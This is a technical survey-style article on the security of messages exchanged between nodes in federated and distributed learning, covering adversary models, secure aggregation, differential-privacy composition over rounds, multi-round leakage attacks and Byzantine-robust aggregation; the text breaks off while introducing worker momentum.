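# Security of communication between nodes in distributed learning

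## What nodes exchange and who can get at it

In distributed learning, several machines, called nodes, train one machine-learning model together. Each node does part of the computation and sends other nodes the results they need to continue. People train models this way when the model or dataset is too big for one machine, or when the data belongs to people or organisations that will not hand it over, such as phone users or hospitals. In the second case, they usually use federated learning, in which nodes called clients keep their data and send a server only what they have computed from it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm.

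Unlike a machine that trains alone, nodes that train together exchange messages, often over hundreds or thousands of rounds, and an adversary might read, alter or block any of them. The points where an adversary could do this make up the system's attack surface. *Private Knowledge Sharing in Distributed Learning* (Supeksala, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) claims that "communication channels between nodes provide a larger attack surface for adversaries", and that a system which needs more rounds of communication is exposed to more vulnerabilities. The paper, a survey, asserts both claims in its introduction without a measurement or a proof, and then assumes that the communication phase is prone to attack.

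Eight years earlier, McMahan and colleagues had claimed nearly the reverse, that federated learning can reduce privacy and security risks by limiting the attack surface to the device instead of the device and the cloud. Most of this disagreement comes from the baseline. McMahan and colleagues were comparing federated learning with a company that copies everyone's raw data into a data centre and stores it there. Supeksala and colleagues do not name a baseline, but they most naturally mean a single machine that already holds all the data. Against that baseline the first claim is close to true by definition, since a single machine sends no messages to other nodes that could be intercepted. It is much less clear how much the extra surface matters and whether it grows with the number of rounds. The following sections test both claims, first against proofs, then against controlled experiments and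 the record of deployed systems.

### One round of federated averaging

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks some clients from those available. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model and a program for training it.
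3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects the results and combines them, and may drop clients that are too slow.
5. The server updates the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

Suppose a model has a single parameter (a number that training adjusts), currently set to 2.0. Client A trains on its 30 examples and gets 1.7. Client B trains on its 10 examples and gets 2.1. The server averages the two results, weighted by each client's number of examples, to get (30 × 1.7 + 10 × 2.1) / 40 = 1.8, and sends out 1.8 at the start of the next round. Real models have millions or billions of parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each one.

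How much a client does before it reports depends on the scheme. In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction and rate at which the error changes, and sends that. If *w* stands for the parameters, *g*ₖ for client *k*'s gradient, *n*ₖ for its number of examples, *n* for the total and η for the step size, the server computes

*w*(next) = *w* − η · Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · *g*ₖ

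In federated averaging (FedAvg), the client takes many gradient steps locally and then sends the server the net result. A client with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of 50 takes 60 steps and sends one message. It can send its new parameters or only the change in them. Both give the server the same information, because the server has the starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to save bandwidth, and it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised gradient descent. If fewer rounds mean less exposure, FedAvg also improves security. Each of its messages also combines more local work.

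An update never contains more information about the client than the client's data does, and it usually contains far less, but it can still contain the sensitive part. McMahan and colleagues give an example in a footnote of a model whose input records which words occur in a text. The gradient is zero for the parameters of any word the user never typed, so the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. Gradient inversion goes much further and reconstructs training data from an update.

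### Other arrangements

Peer-to-peer learning does not use a server. Each node takes a local training step and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. There is no single shared model at any moment, but under the right conditions the local models converge towards one another. Avent and colleagues point out that somebody still has to choose the model, the algorithm and the settings, so removing the server does not remove every central authority.

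Split learning divides the model between client and server, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) describes. The client runs its data through the first layers and sends the server the activations, which are the outputs of the last of those layers. The server runs the remaining layers, compares the prediction with the correct answer and calculates how the error would change with each activation. It sends these gradients back, and the client uses them to adjust its own layers. This exchange happens for every batch of data, whereas a FedAvg client sends one message after many batches.

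In federated distillation, nodes exchange predictions instead of parameters. Each node runs its own model on a shared set of inputs, and the nodes then train on each other's predictions. The models can have different structures as long as they perform the same task.

More recently, groups have begun to train language models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) by peers who could join and leave freely. The peers exchanged pseudo-gradients, the net change to the model after a stretch of local training, and compressed them by a factor of more than 146. A pseudo-gradient is the same sort of object as a FedAvg update. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Each node held only part of the model,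 so no party ever had all of it, and nodes had to pass intermediate results to each other, much as in split learning.

*Agora* used a public collection of web text, so a leaked gradient reveals little private information. The organisers have more reason to worry about model theft and harmful contributions, because an adversary can become a node just by signing up. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier volunteer run in which the organisers admitted only nodes on an approved list. Each node held a full copy of the model, and the organisers assumed that every gradient was correct.

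### Kinds of message

Nearly all messages between nodes are of four kinds: parameters and gradients, model outputs, activations, and samples. Samples can be raw data or synthetic records that a client generates to resemble its own data.

Other authors cut things up differently. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, use four levels: data, models, extracted knowledge and results. The most careful attempt is that of Vargas Guerrero, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Weights and Gradients*, who start from a definition. A federated message is the output of some function that a node applies to its local data and to whatever shared state it has received:

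*M*ₖ = *F*ₖ(*D*ₖ, θ)

Here *D*ₖ is the data of node *k*, and θ is the shared state, such as the current model or a question from the server. The message must depend on the data but must not be the raw data. Messages can be sorted into three groups. Model structures and parameters include gradients and FedAvg updates. Statistical summaries, such as counts, means and histograms, often answer a question about a population and need not be used for training. Data-conditioned representations include activations, synthetic samples and the predictions that nodes exchange in distillation.

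That last group is too broad for questions of security because it includes both activations and distillation outputs. A client computes an activation from one private record, while a distillation output is the client's prediction on an input that everybody already has, so it reflects the private data only through what the model has learned. Vargas Guerrero and colleagues give the whole group a single privacy grade of "low", compared with "medium" for updates of deep models. The grades are their own judgement, and they plan experiments to compare message types under equal conditions but have not run them yet.

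A review of 202 publications examined which kinds of message researchers study. The papers came from Google Scholar and other indexes, and from following citations forwards and backwards. They were screened in two stages, and the review included those that introduced, modified or benchmarked the form of the message. Parameters and their updates were the largest category, but the other two groups grew markedly from about 2021. The review presents this as a shift in the field, which may well be right, but its design cannot show how large the shift is. The search terms were phrases such as "Federated Analytics", "Vertical Federated Learning" and "Synthetic Data Federated Learning", which pick out work on unusual messages, and the review excluded convergence proofs that take the ordinary parameter update as given. It is also described as work in progress, with two large databases, Scopus and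 Web of Science, still to search. The review is good evidence that messages now take many forms, though only weak evidence of how common each form is.

### Why a count of messages does not measure risk

The number of exposed messages depends on how the nodes are connected. If ten clients each receive the model from a server and send back one update per round, 500 rounds of training produce 10 × 2 × 500 = 10,000 messages. If ten peers all send to each other without a server, each sends nine messages per round, for a total of 10 × 9 × 500 = 45,000. In general, *m* clients over *T* rounds exchange 2*mT* messages through a server, while *m* fully connected peers exchange *m*(*m* − 1)*T*. Designers usually keep peer-to-peer networks sparse for this reason. If the ten peers form a ring and send only to their two neighbours, they exchange 10,000 messages, the same number as with a server.

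Training on phones produces many more messages. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, which by the same arithmetic comes to 50,000 to 100 million messages.

These totals do not measure danger. If ten clients each uploaded their raw data to a data centre once, they would send only ten messages, but those messages would contain all of their data.

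The total also doesn't show whose data is at stake. In the example with a server, the clients send 5,000 updates. If the same ten hospitals take part in every round, each sends 500 updates about the same patients. If the server picks ten new phones every round, 5,000 people each send one. An adversary who collects every update gets 5,000 in both cases, but with the hospitals he gets hundreds based on the same records. Avent and colleagues expect that a phone will usually take part in a given training task only once, whereas organisations can join every round.

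The second claim of Supeksala and colleagues is plausible because an adversary gets repeated looks at the same data. Vargas Guerrero and colleagues reason that every message exposes some fraction of the information in a dataset, and that an adversary can compare consecutive rounds to isolate single records. They conclude that many rounds "strictly" degrade privacy. But two updates from the same data overlap, and the second may add a lot to what the adversary knows or next to nothing, so the number of updates alone doesn't show how much the adversary has learned.

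Some attacks do not need many messages. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) tabulates which attacks work in a single round. It lists poisoning, the sending of harmful data or updates, as possible in one round, but the reconstruction of training inputs as needing several. A similar table by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, lists reconstruction as possible in one round. If one message is enough, an attacker can do the damage in the first round, and the other 499 rounds matter less than their number suggests.

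Finally, protection itself adds messages. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, originally took five exchanges in each training round, according to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022): clients advertise keys, share keys, send masked updates, check consistency and help remove the masks. If each client sends and receives one message per exchange, the 10,000 messages in the example become 50,000.

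### Four adversaries

How useful a message is to an adversary depends on the adversary's position. A network adversary is an outsider on the route between nodes. An honest-but-curious node follows the protocol, but whoever controls it tries to learn private data from the messages it receives. A malicious server alters the model it sends out so that clients' replies reveal more. A Byzantine node may send anything, including messages designed to do harm. In each case, the adversary is the person who controls the machine or connection, who may be an intruder rather than the owner.

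| Adversary | Reading | Altering | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network adversary | Contents of unencrypted traffic. With encryption, only who sends to whom, when and how much | Possible where messages lack authentication | Yes: can drop, delay or jam traffic |
| Honest-but-curious node | Everything that reaches it. A server gets every client's update, a client gets the model in the rounds it joins | No, by definition | No, by definition |
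| Malicious server | Every client's update in every round | Yes: can change the model or the training program it sends out | Yes: can leave clients out or discard their updates |
| Byzantine node | Everything that reaches it | Yes, but only the messages it sends itself | Only by withholding its own messages |

Only the network adversary attacks the channel. The other adversaries are endpoints, and the protocol itself delivers messages to them. Much of the exposure comes from having more parties and would remain even if the channel were perfectly secure, so Supeksala and colleagues are at best half right to attribute the larger attack surface to channels.

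The server is the best position for an attacker to hold. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) observes that most work assumes a trustworthy server, although the server may be curious, or an intruder may hijack it during training. A malicious server can change the model's structure as well as its parameters, according to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024). Avent and colleagues consider an adversary who sees everything on the server and also controls a fraction of the clients. They warn that a malicious server could also invent clients, known as a Sybil attack.

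### What three protections do, and against whom

**Encryption with authentication** protects the contents of messages from the network adversary. The sender scrambles each message with a key so that only the intended receiver can read it, and attaches a code that lets the receiver detect any change made on the way. The adversary can still see the timing and size of messages, and can still block them.

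Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from the node that receives it. When a client encrypts its update for the server, the server decrypts it, so an honest-but-curious server sees exactly what it would have seen without encryption. Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it, but it doesn't protect against a Byzantine node, because a poisoned update from a genuine client passes both checks.

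**Secure aggregation** hides each client's update from the server. The server needs only the sum of the updates to average them, so the protocol reveals nothing else to it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) do this with masks that cancel in the sum, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 7, 12 and 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 122 becomes 22. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. A and B draw 30, A and C draw 85, and B and C draw 41.

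- A sends 7 + 30 + 85 = 122, which becomes 22.
- B sends 12 − 30 + 41 = 23.
- C sends 5 − 85 − 41 = −121, which becomes 79.

The server adds 22, 23 and 79 to get 124, which wraps around modulo 100 to 24, the sum of 7, 12 and 5. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. On its own, each of the three messages looks like a random number between 0 and 99.

Phones often drop out, which breaks this simple version. If C disappears before sending, the server gets 22 + 23 = 45 instead of 19, because C's masks no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split its mask secrets into shares in advance and distribute them among the other clients, so that enough of the remaining clients can together rebuild the masks of one that drops out. But if C's message was only late, the server would already have C's masks when it arrived, and could add 85 and 41 to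 79 to get C's update, 5. To prevent this, each client also adds a second, private mask to its update. For each client, the remaining clients reveal shares of either the pairwise masks or the private mask, never both.

The guarantee depends on how the server behaves. With *n* clients, more than *n*/2 must help with the unmasking if the server is only curious. The threshold rises to 2*n*/3 if the server may misreport who dropped out, and to 4*n*/5 if it can also read the memory of some clients. A gap remains in the initial key exchange. Phones have no independent way to reach each other, so they send their keys through the server, and a malicious server could replace those keys with its own. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk, arguing that the code for this step is small enough for outsiders to audit.

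Avent and colleagues list further limits. The server still sees each round's sum, which can leak information, especially when an adversary compares sums over many rounds. A server that runs B and C as fake clients can subtract 12 and 5 from 24 to get A's value. The protocol also cannot check that an update is sensible, so the masks that hide an honest client's data also hide a Byzantine node's poisoned update.

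**Differential privacy** limits what anyone can infer from a result, whoever they are and whatever else they know. The idea is to add enough random noise that the result would look much the same with or without any one record. Formally, a randomised procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

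With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that had a 10% chance without the record can have at most about a 27% chance with it. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 11%, and an observer learns almost nothing about whether the record was there. In federated learning, designers often let the two datasets differ by all the records of one client, which gives a stronger guarantee. To achieve it, they cap the size of each client's update and add noise. The guarantee weakens as more results about the same data are released, so designers need to track the total privacy loss over all rounds.

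Whom the noise protects against depends on who adds it. Suppose the sum of 100 updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. A trusted server can add it once, which protects clients from each other and from everyone who later sees the model, but not from the server. Clients who distrust the server can each add the full 10 before sending. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so the sum then carries noise of 100, which makes the model less accurate. If secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, each client can add noise of 1, and the sum carries the required 10. But if 20 of the 100 clients drop out, the noise falls to about 8.9 and the guarantee weakens, so cautious designers have each client add somewhat more than its share.

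## Proofs about leakage over many rounds

Secure aggregation can hide every client's update perfectly in each single round and still fail over several, because the server can compare the sums.

### Solving for individual updates

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case with three clients. Clients 1 and 2 take part in the first round, 2 and 3 in the second, and 1 and 3 in the third. Suppose each client's model is a single number, and the server sees the sums 7, 14 and 11. Each client is in two of the sums, so the sums add up to twice the total of the three models. They add up to 32, so the total is 16. The first sum leaves out client 3, so client 3 has 16 − 7 = 9. Likewise, client 1 has 16 − 14 = 2 and client 2 has 16 − 11 = 5. The server has recovered every client's model without breaking any cryptography. With a real model, it solves the same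 three equations for each parameter.

This works only if each client sends the same value both times. As their worst case, So and colleagues assume that local models barely change between rounds. This assumption roughly holds late in training, when the model has converged, or if the server keeps sending out the same global model. When the local models change, each round adds new unknowns along with its new equation, and the server can only approximate the individual models.

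With *N* clients there are *N* unknowns, and each round provides one equation, so the server needs at least *N* rounds to work out everybody's model. (It can isolate one client in two rounds, if the second group is the first group without that client.) So and colleagues prove that under random selection *N* rounds are nearly always enough. If the server picks *K* of the *N* clients at random each round, and both *K* and *N* − *K* are at least some fixed fraction of *N*, it can recover every client's model after *N* rounds with probability at least

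1 − 2e^(−*c*′*N*)

where *c*′ is a positive constant that depends on the fraction. The number of rounds needed is thus linear in the number of clients. The condition on *K* fits a group of hospitals much better than an app with millions of phones, of which only a thousand or so train in any round. And if each phone joins only once, no two sums have a client in common, and comparing them gains the server nothing.

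So and colleagues also tried the attack. They trained a small image classifier with 40 clients, 8 per round, and estimated the individual models from 40 consecutive rounds near the end of training. The squared error averaged 0.17% of the squared size of a client's model. This low error doesn't by itself show a serious leak, because late in training every client's model resembles the shared one, and a server that guessed the shared model would probably have a small error too. The private information is in the small difference between a client's model and the shared one, which this measure doesn't isolate.

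In that attack the server knows who took part in each round. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows that the server can often work out who took part. It uses the logs that federated systems keep for maintenance, which might record that a phone trained three times in the last ten rounds. For each user, the server searches for an attendance pattern that fits both the logs and the sums. In simulations with up to 1,024 users, Lam and colleagues recovered the complete attendance record, and with it the individual updates. The server held the model fixed, but clients running FedAvg still sent somewhat different updates each time. With 100 such users and 200 rounds, the attack recovered attendance exactly in most settings. Larger groups and coarser logs made the attack harder, but the server could compensate by watching more rounds.

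Proofs that a protocol is secure over many rounds do not necessarily rule out these attacks. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that, because its protocol uses fresh randomness every round, the servers learn nothing beyond each round's sum, but the attacks need only those sums.

To prevent this leakage, So and colleagues sort the clients into fixed batches whose members always take part together or not at all. Suppose there are eight clients in four batches, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and the server wants four clients per round. It picks two batches, which it can do in six ways. Every sum now includes both clients 1 and 2 or neither, so no calculation can separate them, however many rounds the server watches. It can learn at most the sum for a batch. So and colleagues also prove that any selection scheme with this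 guarantee must use batches.

This protection slows training, because one missing client makes a whole batch unavailable. If each client drops out with probability *p*, a batch of *T* clients is complete with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, and the server has to skip the round when too few batches are complete. With 120 clients, 12 of them needed per round, and a dropout rate of 30%, the formula of So and colleagues predicts that the server skips almost no rounds with batches of three, 30% with batches of six, and 87% with batches of twelve. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, batches of six gave moderate protection and reached 65.0% accuracy, about the same as the 64.6% for random selection, while batches of twelve reached only 55.7%. The protection assumes that the server follows the selection rule and doesn't fill the batches with fake clients.

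### Adding up privacy loss

Differential privacy deals with repetition by explicit arithmetic, known as composition. Suppose each of *k* rounds is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and an observer sees the results of all of them. By basic composition, the losses simply add up:

ε(total) = *k*ε and δ(total) = *k*δ

Advanced composition gives a smaller ε over many rounds, in exchange for a small additional slack δ′ that the designer chooses:

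ε(total) = ε · √(2*k* · ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε · (e^ε − 1) and δ(total) = *k*δ + δ′

The square root appears because the evidence in any one round is partly random. The noise sometimes makes a record look present and sometimes absent, and over many rounds these errors partly cancel. The second term is the evidence's slight average drift towards the truth, which doesn't cancel and becomes the larger term over very many rounds.

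With ε = 0.1 per round and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term after 100 rounds is 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) ≈ 4.8 and the second is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 1.05, for a total of about 5.9. After 1,000 rounds the terms are 15.2 and 10.5, for a total of 25.7. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) states a tighter version of the theorem that divides the second term by e^ε + 1, which roughly halves it.

| Rounds | Simple addition | Advanced composition | Version stated by Annamalai |
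|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 20.2 |

For short runs, simple addition is better. Modern methods improve on all three columns by tracking the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and converting it to ε only at the end. They also account for the lower exposure of a record that enters only a random fraction of the batches. If the noise is held constant, their totals still grow without limit.

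An ε of 5.9 lets a result become up to about 365 times as likely when a record is present, so a 0.1% chance could rise to 37%. With an ε of 25.7, the factor is over 100 billion, and the guarantee rules out practically nothing. But these are upper bounds on leakage and don't predict that an attack will succeed. Researchers can test a bound with an audit, in which they train many times with and without one record and try to tell from the results which runs included it. According to Annamalai, audits that looked only at the final model mostly found much less leakage than the bound allowed, either because the auditors' attacks were too weak or because the bound was too loose.

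Protecting more rounds reduces accuracy even if nobody attacks. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) combines noise with secure aggregation, and finds that privacy losses compose over rounds just as they would without secure aggregation. One of its plans divides the total privacy budget equally among rounds. A total ε of 1 over 100 rounds leaves 0.01 per round by simple addition, or about 0.02 by advanced composition. Over 1,000 rounds it leaves 0.001 or about 0.006, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

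Only the rounds that use a client's data count towards that client's privacy loss. A phone that joins one round out of 1,000 has a total ε of 0.1, because the server's later steps only process what it already has. A hospital that joins every round has the full ε of 25.7.

### Hiding the intermediate models

Composition assumes an observer who sees the result of every round. Someone who receives only the final model sees far less, so the claim by Vargas Guerrero and colleagues that more rounds always degrade privacy may not hold in that case.

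To illustrate the difference, suppose the model is a single number. In each round, the computer halves it, adds 1 if a certain record is in the data, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10. After many rounds, the record has shifted the number by almost 2, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 11.5. These figures hardly change between round 100 and round 10,000, so someone who sees only the final number can barely tell whether the record was in the data, however long the process runs.

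Somebody who sees every number can do much better by subtracting half of each number from the next, which leaves 1 or 0 plus that round's noise. Averaging 100 of these results cuts the noise to 1, and averaging 10,000 cuts it to 0.1, which is small enough to tell 1 from 0.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that something similar happens in real training under certain conditions. At each step the algorithm computes the average gradient on a random batch, adds noise, takes a step, and moves the model back into a fixed region if it has left it. The error has to be a convex and smooth function of the parameters, meaning roughly that it forms a single valley and that its slope changes gradually. The privacy loss of the final model then satisfies

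ε ≲ (α*L*² / *n*²σ²) · min(*T*, *Dn* / (*L*η))

Here ε is a bound on the Rényi divergence of order α, *n* is the number of records, σ is the noise level, *T* is the number of steps and η is the step size. *L* is the largest gradient any one record can produce, *D* is the diameter of the region, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The privacy loss grows with every step until *T* reaches about *Dn* / (*L*η), and then stops growing.

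The proof compares two runs whose data differ in one record. Because the region is bounded, the two models can never be more than *D* apart, however long they train. When the loss is convex, small gradient steps on the same data don't push the models further apart, and the fresh noise added at each step helps mask the earlier difference between them. So only the last stretch of training counts toward the bound on leakage.

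That stretch can be long. With 10,000 records, *D* = 1, *L* = 1 and η = 0.1, the privacy loss stops growing after roughly 100,000 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps gets no benefit from the limit. Altschuler and Talwar also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case the final model leaks more with each step up to that point, even if nobody sees the earlier models. The limit comes sooner if the valley curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount (strong convexity). Ye and Shokri (2022) proved a similar limit for that case in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State*.

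These results suggest that privacy loss grows without limit because intermediate messages are exposed. A single machine and a group of nodes can take the same noisy steps on the same data and end up with the same model. The machine's privacy loss is capped if it keeps its intermediate models secret, but the nodes have to share theirs with each other, so the cap no longer applies. Altschuler and Talwar likewise explain that the older bounds account for releasing the whole sequence of models. At least for worst-case datasets, the extra leakage is not merely an artefact of loose proofs, since Annamalai reports that audits with access to every intermediate model have matched the theoretical bound.

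### Neural networks and federated training

Neural networks have non-convex losses with many valleys. Two almost identical models on a ridge between valleys can descend opposite sides, so training can widen a small difference instead of shrinking it. Altschuler and Talwar left open whether a cap on leakage could exist in such cases.

No proof can show that the final model leaks less than all the intermediate models together for every loss function. Annamalai constructs a loss that makes each training step update a running tally, stored in the model, of the evidence that a record is in the training data. With this loss, which nobody would use on purpose, the final model leaks exactly as much as all the intermediate ones together.

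Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, nevertheless prove a cap on privacy loss for a large class of non-convex loss functions on a bounded region. They require that the gradient's values at any two points differ by at most a constant times some power of the distance between the points. Annamalai's loss function doesn't meet this condition. The privacy loss grows for longer and levels off higher than in the convex case.

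If the models stay in a bounded region, some cap on leakage is trivial, because the models can't be more than *D* apart and the last step's noise alone hides part of that gap. Chien and Li's bound is tighter than this. However, they expect its constants to be large for neural networks even where the assumptions hold, so the theorem is of little practical use there yet.

Audits suggest that hiding the intermediate models of non-convex training helps only sometimes. Cebere and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, found no benefit when batches were large relative to the noise. With small batches, leakage about a record levelled off below the standard bound, whereas in convex training it fades towards zero over later steps.

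In *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim about federated training. They study FedAvg with noise added to every client's parameters, and conclude that, for smooth non-convex losses, the privacy loss of the last global model stays bounded however many rounds there are. In one version, the learning rate in round *t* is proportional to 1/*t* while the noise stays the same. The bound after *T* rounds is then √(2 − 1/*T*) times the bound after one round, so it is at most 41% larger however many rounds there are. Ordinary composition gives the same result, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*T*² is never more than 2 − 1/*T*, so the result follows from the shrinking learning rate and doesn't depend on hiding the intermediate models.

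With a constant learning rate, the claim seems to be wrong as stated. If the loss is linear, it is smooth and its gradient is the same everywhere, so replacing one record shifts the model by the same amount in every round. After *T* rounds the shift is *T* times as large, while the noise has grown only by a factor of √*T*, so the final model reveals the record more clearly as *T* increases. Restricting the model to a bounded region would limit the shift, but Sun and colleagues do not assume such a restriction.

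*Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025), which studies federated learning over radio channels, does assume a bounded region, and notes that without one, the privacy loss again grows linearly with the number of rounds. Its bound also requires that only the final model is made public. If the base station, which acts as the server, is honest but curious and sees the updates in each round, the loss generally no longer levels off.

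Ordinary federated learning can't meet that second condition for its own nodes, because the server and the clients need every intermediate model to continue training, and secure aggregation doesn't hide these models. The caps can therefore protect the training data from a customer who receives only the finished model, and to some extent from a client who joins a single round. Designers still have to rely on composition for the server and for clients who join repeatedly.

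## Proofs about tampering over many rounds

An observer who sees many rounds can average away the noise that hides a record. A Byzantine node, which may send anything, also gains from repetition. Honest nodes' gradients differ by chance, so the attacker can add the same small bias every round and pass it off as chance variation.

### Limiting influence within one round

If the server takes a plain average, an attacker can control the result without making its messages look honest. Suppose nine honest nodes each send 1, and an attacker controls a tenth node and wants the average to be −100. The tenth node sends −1,009, and the average is (9 − 1,009) / 10 = −100. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, point out that a single faulty machine can ruin training this way. Averaging a random subset of the messages doesn't help in their model,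 because the attacker knows the server's random choices.

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a statistic that is harder for a Byzantine node to shift. Suppose four honest nodes send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and a Byzantine node sends 1,000. The average of the honest values is 0.975, but the average of all five is about 201.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately, which gives 1.0.
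- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, which gives about 1.03.
- Krum picks the one message that is closest to its nearest neighbours. With *n* nodes, *b* of them Byzantine, it adds up each message's squared distances to the *n* − *b* − 2 nearest others, here two. The lowest total is 0.02, for 0.9.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use a general condition that covers such rules. If *x̄* is the average of the honest messages, the result *A* of the rule must satisfy

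‖*A* − *x̄*‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖² over honest nodes *i*)

A smaller constant κ means a better rule, but κ can't be lower than *b* / (*n* − 2*b*), which is 1/3 for 10 Byzantine nodes out of 50. The error an attacker can cause is proportional to how much the honest messages differ, so if they are all identical, the rule returns exactly the right answer.

Robust rules can also harm training when nobody attacks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits, half of them of one digit and a quarter of another. With the median or Krum, the classifier learned only those two digits, because the rules discarded the gradients from rarer digits as outliers.

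### A small push in every round

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, noticed that existing defences treated each round separately. In their attack, the Byzantine nodes estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest messages from their own data, and all send the same value, slightly off the mean. If attackers control 24 of 50 nodes, their value becomes the median if two honest nodes lie further out. Baruch and colleagues put this value 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, because about 2 in 50 draws from a normal distribution exceed that. But only 26 nodes are honest, so on average only one would lie beyond 1.75. To expect two, the attackers would have to use about 1.4.

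A made-up example shows how such pushes add up. Suppose the model is a single number *x* and the loss is 0.05*x*², so the best value is 0, the curvature is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.1*x*. The step size is also 0.1. Honest gradients have a standard deviation σ of 1, and a fraction δ = 0.1 of the nodes is Byzantine. According to Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, attackers can hide a bias of the order of σ√δ in each round, which is about 0.316 here. Every round then changes the model to

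*x*(next) = *x* − 0.1 · (0.1*x* − 0.316) = 0.99*x* + 0.0316

Starting from 0, the model after *t* rounds is at 3.16 · (1 − 0.99^*t*).

| Rounds | Shift from the best value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 3.1 |
| No limit | 3.16 |

Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, and the model would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The constant push does far more damage, but the damage levels off because the honest gradient pulls the model back harder the further it moves from 0. At 3.16, the pull equals the push. On a flatter loss, the pull is weaker. With a curvature of 0.01, the shift would be 3.0 after 100 rounds and 12.4 after 500, and it would eventually level off at 31.6.

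Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a whole class of rules can't avoid this kind of damage. Let δ be the fraction of Byzantine nodes, σ² the variance of the honest gradients, and μ the smallest curvature of the loss. Consider any method that takes no account of which node sent which message. If there are enough nodes, then for any number of rounds there is a problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

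δσ² / μ

In the example this is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1, and the final shift of 3.16 raises the loss by 0.5.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, every node is honest, but the data contain a rare and important kind of example. In each round, a few nodes draw such an example and send an unusual gradient. In the second, the data contain no such examples, and Byzantine nodes send the same unusual gradients in the same numbers. With δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, about one node in 60 sends a gradient that differs from the rest by 7.7. If μ = 0.1, the best models in the two situations are 1.3 apart. But with probability at least one half, the server gets the same collection of messages in both situations throughout, so whatever it does, it will be wrong in at least one of them.

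Karimireddy and colleagues describe the result as showing that training eventually diverges, which is stronger than what they prove. They prove a lower bound on the error that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. This means that further training can't repair the damage from attackers, but not that the damage grows as training continues. Without attackers, further training would gradually remove the error due to noise. The bound is also for the worst case, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) expressly avoids claiming that every method without memory fails on every problem.

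The variance σ² includes any noise that clients add for differential privacy. That noise protects their data but also makes a Byzantine node's tampering harder to detect.

### Momentum for each node

In the proof, genuine unusual gradients come from different nodes each time, while an attack comes from the same Byzantine nodes. A server can use this difference only if messages carry some history of the node that sent them. Remembering past totals isn't enough. Karimireddy and colleagues' own rule, centred clipping, starts from the previous round's result and limits how far each message can move the new result from it, but it also lost much of its accuracy under repeated small pushes.

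Their solution is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient *g*, each honest node sends a running average *m* of its gradients:

*m*(new) = (1 − β) · *g* + β · *m*(old)

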